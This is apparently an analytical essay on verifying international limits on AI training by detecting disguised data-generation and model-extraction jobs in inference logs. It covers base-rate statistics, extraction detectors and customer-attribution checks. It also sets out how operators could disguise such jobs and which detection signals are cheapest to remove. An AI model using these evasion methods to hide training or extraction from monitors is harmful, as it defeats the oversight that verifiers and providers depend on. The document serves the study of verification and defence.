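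*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a check that doesn't require identifying the model. The check relies on a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. In inference, a site's work divides into many small computations, each with a small input, a small output and a modest amount of arithmetic. The verifier caps all three. An operator could try to cut a training run into small pieces, but each piece would have to start from the weights the last one left, and those are far too large to pass as a prompt. The paper's central argument is that a data centre couldn't pass the check during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to beat it.

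The following comparison assumes that a 100-billion-parameter model does all the work with nothing in its cache, and that a token takes four bytes.

| One computation | Input | Output | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A FinePhrase rewrite | 4 KB | 1.4 KB | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| An average Chutes request | 23 KB | 1.6 KB | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| A typical coding-agent call | 480 KB | 0.9 KB | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| A training run at the draft treaty's limit | 6.8 TB | 200 GB | 10²⁴ |

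Each computation in the rewriting job is far smaller than the training run, and smaller than the average customer request on all three measures. A limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude most customers. The job is unusual only in its number of computations, so limits on single computations can't catch it, and a limit on the total would apply equally to a successful chatbot.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that doesn't use replay. It divides the processors into small groups and limits each group's outside traffic to a level that is enough for inference but too low for frontier training. It also sends incoming requests to groups at random, which makes it harder to spread one training run over several groups. Random routing has almost no effect on data-generation jobs, because their requests usually don't depend on one another. It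 could slow coding agents more, because they lose much of their cache when the next call goes to a different copy of the model. The design would need to keep each session in one group to avoid that loss.

Rules about how a model may be used come closer to the problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes a system that could enforce agreements to run only approved models, and only for uses that aren't on a prohibited list. The system's secure cluster holds the full prompts and answers, so a program there could check them and report only whether they comply.

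That program would work well against an undisguised job. If the 22 sampled records came from a run like FinePhrase, each would open with one of four instructions. The same test would be much less useful against SYNTH's varied questions. The prohibited list could include "writing training data", but a prompt can ask for training data without saying that is what it's for.

An agreement could go further and permit only approved uses, such as translation, programming help and mathematics tutoring. This would be far more intrusive, since customers with other purposes would need permission. It also might not help much, because developers most want to train on answers to programming and mathematics questions. An operator could generate those answers under an approved use and keep them for training.

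The verifier can learn more from the same records by sampling them differently. Twenty-two records scattered over a year show little about the account that sent them. If the verifier instead asks for all of one account's records from one day, the cluster can check whether the requests reuse the same source texts evenly, whether anyone follows up on an answer, and whether the account's behaviour fits the business its owner describes. The hashes commit the operator to the records when the traffic passes, so the operator can't alter them before the inspection. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an evader has to disguise a job against future tests as well as current ones.

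The hashes would strengthen the destination test in a similar way. A verifier could ask a declared customer for its own copy of an answer and check it against the operator's record. An invented customer would have no copy to provide, but a friendly company could pass the check, and so could a genuine customer whose answers the operator had copied.

Staff are the most direct source of evidence about purpose, because someone has to decide to train on the text. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are among the easiest to start soon of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know and how well they keep the secret. A training run on thousands of processors for months involves a large team, but a selective job like the one behind DeepSeek's reasoning samples takes only hours, and a few people could run it without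 telling their colleagues what the answers were for.

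## A worked search for a data-generation job

If nobody on the staff tells the verifier about a data-generation job, the verifier has to search the records, using signals that are each too weak to be conclusive alone. How much the search can find depends heavily on how rare these jobs are.

The numbers in this example are invented. A verifier has one week of logs from a large platform, divided into 10,000 request streams, each containing everything one account sent to one model that week. One hundred of the streams are data-generation jobs, and nobody has tried to hide them. The verifier's test flags 95% of the data-generation jobs and 3% of the other streams.

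### Why most flags are wrong

| | Data-generation jobs | Other streams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 297 | 392 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,603 | 9,608 |
| All streams | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 392 flagged streams, about 24%, are data-generation jobs. The 3% error rate applies to the other streams, which outnumber data-generation jobs 99 to one, so false flags outnumber correct ones by about three to one. The test is much better at ruling streams out, since only about one in 1,900 unflagged streams is a data-generation job.

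The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without considering how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to alarms long before the share fell that low.

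Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed intrusions do, and the same holds here. Catching all 100 jobs instead of 95 would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 24% to 25%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would raise it to 76%.

The verifier doesn't know the true number of jobs, and the value of a flag changes with it:

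| Data-generation jobs among 10,000 streams | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 270 | 78% |
| 100 | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0% |

You can't tell which row applies by counting the flags, because a platform with no data-generation jobs would also produce 392 flags if the test's false-alarm rate were 3.9% instead of 3%.

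### Adding up evidence

Combining signals can help. A signal's likelihood ratio is how common it is among data-generation jobs divided by how common it is among other streams. It updates the odds that a stream is a data-generation job:

odds after = odds before × P(signal | data-generation job) / P(signal | other stream)

Before any test, the odds are 1 to 99. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.03, or about 32, which raises the odds to 32 to 99, a probability of 24%, as before. If a second test were equally good and its errors were independent of the first's, a flag from both would raise the probability to 91%.

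Tests whose errors are unrelated are hard to find. Suppose the verifier looks at three signals, again with invented rates:

| Signal | Data-generation jobs that show it | Other streams that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load day and night | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| High concurrency | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Prompts that use every source text equally often | 70% | 7% | 10 |

Multiplying all three is wrong because steady load and high concurrency often have the same cause, a long queue of work that nobody is waiting for. The library translating its newspapers would show both. The multiplication gives 160, and a mistaken probability of 62% for a stream that shows every signal.

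Suppose that, among streams with steady load, 95% of data-generation jobs and 80% of the others also have high concurrency. Once the verifier has seen the steady load, high concurrency multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The three signals together multiply the odds by about 48, and the probability falls from 62% to 32%. A flat power reading would add almost nothing, since it reflects the same full queue.

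Evidence from different days can overlap too. A shop whose product descriptions look like a data-generation job on Monday will look like one on Tuesday, so seven flags in a week may be little more evidence than one. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran into a similar problem when testing detectors on logs of real chatbot conversations. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would normally suggest a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and those in the same week drew on the same traffic. If we count weeks instead, the results show only that the rate was below about 12%.

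Where each week does bring fresh evidence, Khilar gives the average time to detection as roughly

weeks = ln(1/α) / D

where α is the chance of a false alarm the verifier will accept and D is the average logarithm of the weekly likelihood ratio. If a typical week triples the odds and α is 1%, detection takes about four weeks. If a disguise cuts the weekly factor to 1.1, it takes about 48. Disguise therefore delays detection without preventing it, as long as the job keeps running. DeepSeek made its reasoning samples in about ten hours, so a similar job would be over before the second week's evidence came in.

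Checking every week also gives a test more chances to raise a false alarm. In Khilar's trials, a weekly test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% raised at least one alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of the runs with no offenders. A stricter rule held the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it typically took three weeks to catch an undisguised campaign that the weekly test caught in the first week.

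### The same search against a disguised job

Now suppose the operator varies its prompts, spreads the requests over the day and mixes the job with customer traffic. The test's false-alarm rate is still 3%, but it catches only 20% of the jobs. It flags 20 data-generation jobs and 297 other streams, so about 6% of its flags are correct, and it misses the other 80 jobs.

If investigating a flag takes two staff-days (also an invented figure), the verifier needs about 8 staff-days for each job it finds in the first inspection and 32 in the second.

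The verifier also has to be careful about treating a missing signal as evidence of innocence. By the rates in the table above, 30% of data-generation jobs and 93% of other streams don't use their source texts evenly, so the absence of even use would cut the odds of data generation by about two-thirds. But those rates are for undisguised jobs. If the operator has removed the signal, nearly every data-generation job lacks it too, and its absence shows almost nothing.

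### Tests on request logs

Researchers have tested detectors of this general kind, mostly to catch customers who collect a provider's answers to train a rival model without permission. Researchers call this model extraction or distillation. From the provider's side, it is a data-generation job run by a tenant.

The simplest task is telling software from people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) classified 19,823 sessions in which users attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The most useful clues were the number of requests, the variety of network addresses and the regularity of the timing. The classifier labelled 4.4% of the sessions as automated but, according to the paper, probably mistook some methodical people for programs. Even a perfect classifier of this type would help the verifier little, because coding agents and other software already send much of the traffic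 from paying customers.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that examines what prompts are about. It converts each prompt in a group of 1,500 to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the group as a whole differs from past customer prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary groups and every group made up entirely of extraction prompts. When only 5% of the prompts were extraction prompts, it flagged 59% of groups of 1,500 and about 1% of groups of 100.

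These error rates are probably too optimistic. In most of the comparisons, the ordinary prompts came from a dataset for one task, such as film reviews, so they were much more alike than a commercial platform's traffic. When Khilar tried the same method on real chat logs, the false-alarm rate was 11.6% against a target of 1%, and the method caught the easiest type of campaign in 60% of weeks. If those rates applied to the 10,000 invented streams, only about 5% of flags would be correct.

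Detection also depends on how the offender produces prompts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tried three detectors on batches of 50 prompts. Two caught every batch that a program had written from templates and follow-up questions, and the third caught none. When the offender drew prompts from a pool of mostly real chatbot questions, the detectors caught between 0 and 5% of the batches. The test used only 20 batches of each type and four ordinary batches to measure false alarms, so a single false alarm meant a 25% false-alarm rate.

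In the most realistic test, Khilar split a campaign across 50 simulated accounts, each sending about as many prompts as a typical user. After fixing the design on earlier data, Khilar tested three versions of the detector once on 17 new weeks of conversations. They caught undisguised campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary, the best version caught 50–57% in the main test and the other two caught none.

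Two of Khilar's findings limit what a verifier could do with such a detector. First, it reacted to ordinary benchmarking as readily as to distillation, since groups of accounts working through a standard mathematics benchmark triggered it in about 80% of weeks. Second, the 50 accounts made up 14–50% of those being watched, and at shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms low and still caught campaigns reliably. The share in the invented inspection is 1%, so a test with 95% detection and 3% false alarms is optimistic.

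None of these tests separates data generation from other bulk use, and no published test appears to do so. Building one would require labelled examples, which the public logs lack.

### What each signal costs to lose

An operator will first remove the signals that are easiest to remove, so the verifier should give most weight to the hardest ones. The ranking below runs roughly from hardest to easiest, though the difficulty of removing some signals is measured in different units.

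| Signal | What the operator gives up by losing it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens written and processor-hours used | Throughput | To show half the work, the operator must do half the work |
| Unusual subjects and style of prompts | Data quality | Up to 58% or more of the benefit in one test, nothing in another |
| Large batches | Throughput and energy | About half the output for chat-sized batches, far more for very small ones |
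| Steady load day and night | Delay, or extra processors | Output lost in quiet hours; nothing if the job fills spare capacity |
| High output-to-input ratio | Some throughput | About a fifth more tokens processed if 64 answers share a prompt |
| Fixed prompts | Little | Sometimes a gain, since variety improves training text |
| Recorded sampling settings, streaming | Almost nothing | A changed setting |

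The data-quality figures come from outsiders trying to copy a model. In one test by Liu, Guo and Dong, choosing prompts that looked more ordinary cut the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%, while detection at a 5% share fell only from 84% to 70%. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign collected. Campaigns that escaped all the detectors improved the model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did.

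That result comes from one very small model and one mathematics test. When Khilar used a model that already had the skill and needed only to learn the format of the answers, disguising the job did not make the data less useful. An operator who owns the processors can also add ordinary-looking requests to the job instead of replacing useful ones, which takes more processor time but keeps the data just as good.

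### A provider checking tenants, a state checking an operator

A cloud provider that sells access to models can tolerate a test that is wrong three times out of four, because it can follow up a flag by reading the prompts, looking at how the account pays, and asking the customer what the work is for. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait before responding, as an alternative to acting on every signal when offenders are rare. A provider can easily wait, because it can keep watching the account in the meantime.

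Payment and network records have provided much of the evidence in real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced them partly through network addresses, and in one campaign it found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Finding some of a campaign's accounts this way can expose the rest. In Khilar's simulations, a detector that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts recovered 96–100% of them, though under favourable assumptions.

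A provider can also make customers prove who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's systems can require identity checks when they find signs of abuse, and that the company bans accounts that fail. Neither report gives a false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't tell how many honest customers these measures catch.

Tenants can still split a job among several providers, and some have. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports on a September 2026 advisory from three US agencies. According to the advisory, the companies behind the attacks spread their requests across the model developers' own services, cloud providers, resellers and unofficial proxies.

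A state verifier has few of these advantages. If the operator runs the data-generation job itself, there are no stolen cards or suspicious network addresses to find, and the verifier's questions about the job go to that same operator. Every wrong flag also means accusing another government of breaking an agreement. If 24% of flags were right, the verifier would make about three false accusations for each true one.

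The verifier also has to use the operator's own history to learn what normal traffic looks like, and that history may already include data-generation jobs. Liu, Guo and Dong found that when extraction prompts made up 5% of the reference data, their detector flagged 63% of innocent groups. In Khilar's new weeks, the best version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly while the detectors were learning.

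Scher and Thiergart would ideally verify that nobody is developing or deploying dangerous AI, but they use the absence of large training runs as a proxy. Their methods therefore start from a physical activity that the verifier can look for. Searching logs for evidence of a job's purpose is harder, and it makes more sense for a state verifier to use the search to choose which records to inspect closely than to accuse anyone based on a flag.

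### Matching tokens to customers

The verifier could ask who wanted the answers instead of whether a stream looks suspicious. The customer list suggested earlier for batch work would cover every token the site generated, including those for approved internal use. The verifier would check the total against processor-hours, as before, and contact a sample of the customers. Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for this, but the arithmetic looks promising.

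The hypothetical 1,000-server site generates about 138 billion tokens a day. In this example, the operator secretly generates 7.2 billion of them for its own training and attributes them to invented customers. If the verifier picks 60 tokens at random from the day's log and contacts the supposed buyer of each, it has a 96% chance of picking at least one from the job. If 17 billion such tokens were hidden in a year of output the size of Chutes', the verifier would need about 445 picks for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would have fewer than 445 customers to contact, because a few heavy accounts buy most of the tokens.

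This check avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't depend on honest customers behaving differently from data-generation jobs. An honest customer with unusual traffic passes by confirming its bill. Errors would come from resellers, poorly kept accounts and customers who don't reply.

Staff and free users also generate output that no customer pays for. An agreement could cap the share of such output, but a cap wouldn't stop a selective job. If the cap were 5%, the site could generate 6.9 billion unattributed tokens a day and finish the 17 billion selected tokens in under three days. The 2.4 trillion tokens for a training run at the draft treaty's limit would take almost a year.

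A friendly company could still buy the tokens and confirm the bill, and its payment would go back to the operator. Anthropic's report describes an even harder case, in which the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models. Every answer would match a real customer, even though Moonshot kept copies for training.

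The check also reduces customers' privacy, because a foreign government would learn who uses the site and how much. Reading the prompts would expose far more. According to Anthropic, requests that Chinese companies relayed to Claude contained police surveillance work and working passwords for a Russian government database. Some of the privacy risk remains even if the text is removed, because *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the timing and volume of encrypted traffic were enough to tell different agent behaviours apart.

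The operator could give the verifier coded records instead. Wang and colleagues studied Alibaba logs in which an opaque label replaces each user's name and a hash replaces each 512-token block of a prompt, but they could still work out which requests belonged to the same conversation. A verifier could count tokens per customer from such records and ask for a name only when the random draw picked that customer.

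This would protect the largest customers least. A customer that buys 1% of the tokens has a 99% chance of appearing among 445 picks, so a ministry or large company that relied on the site should expect a foreign inspector to learn its name and how much it uses.
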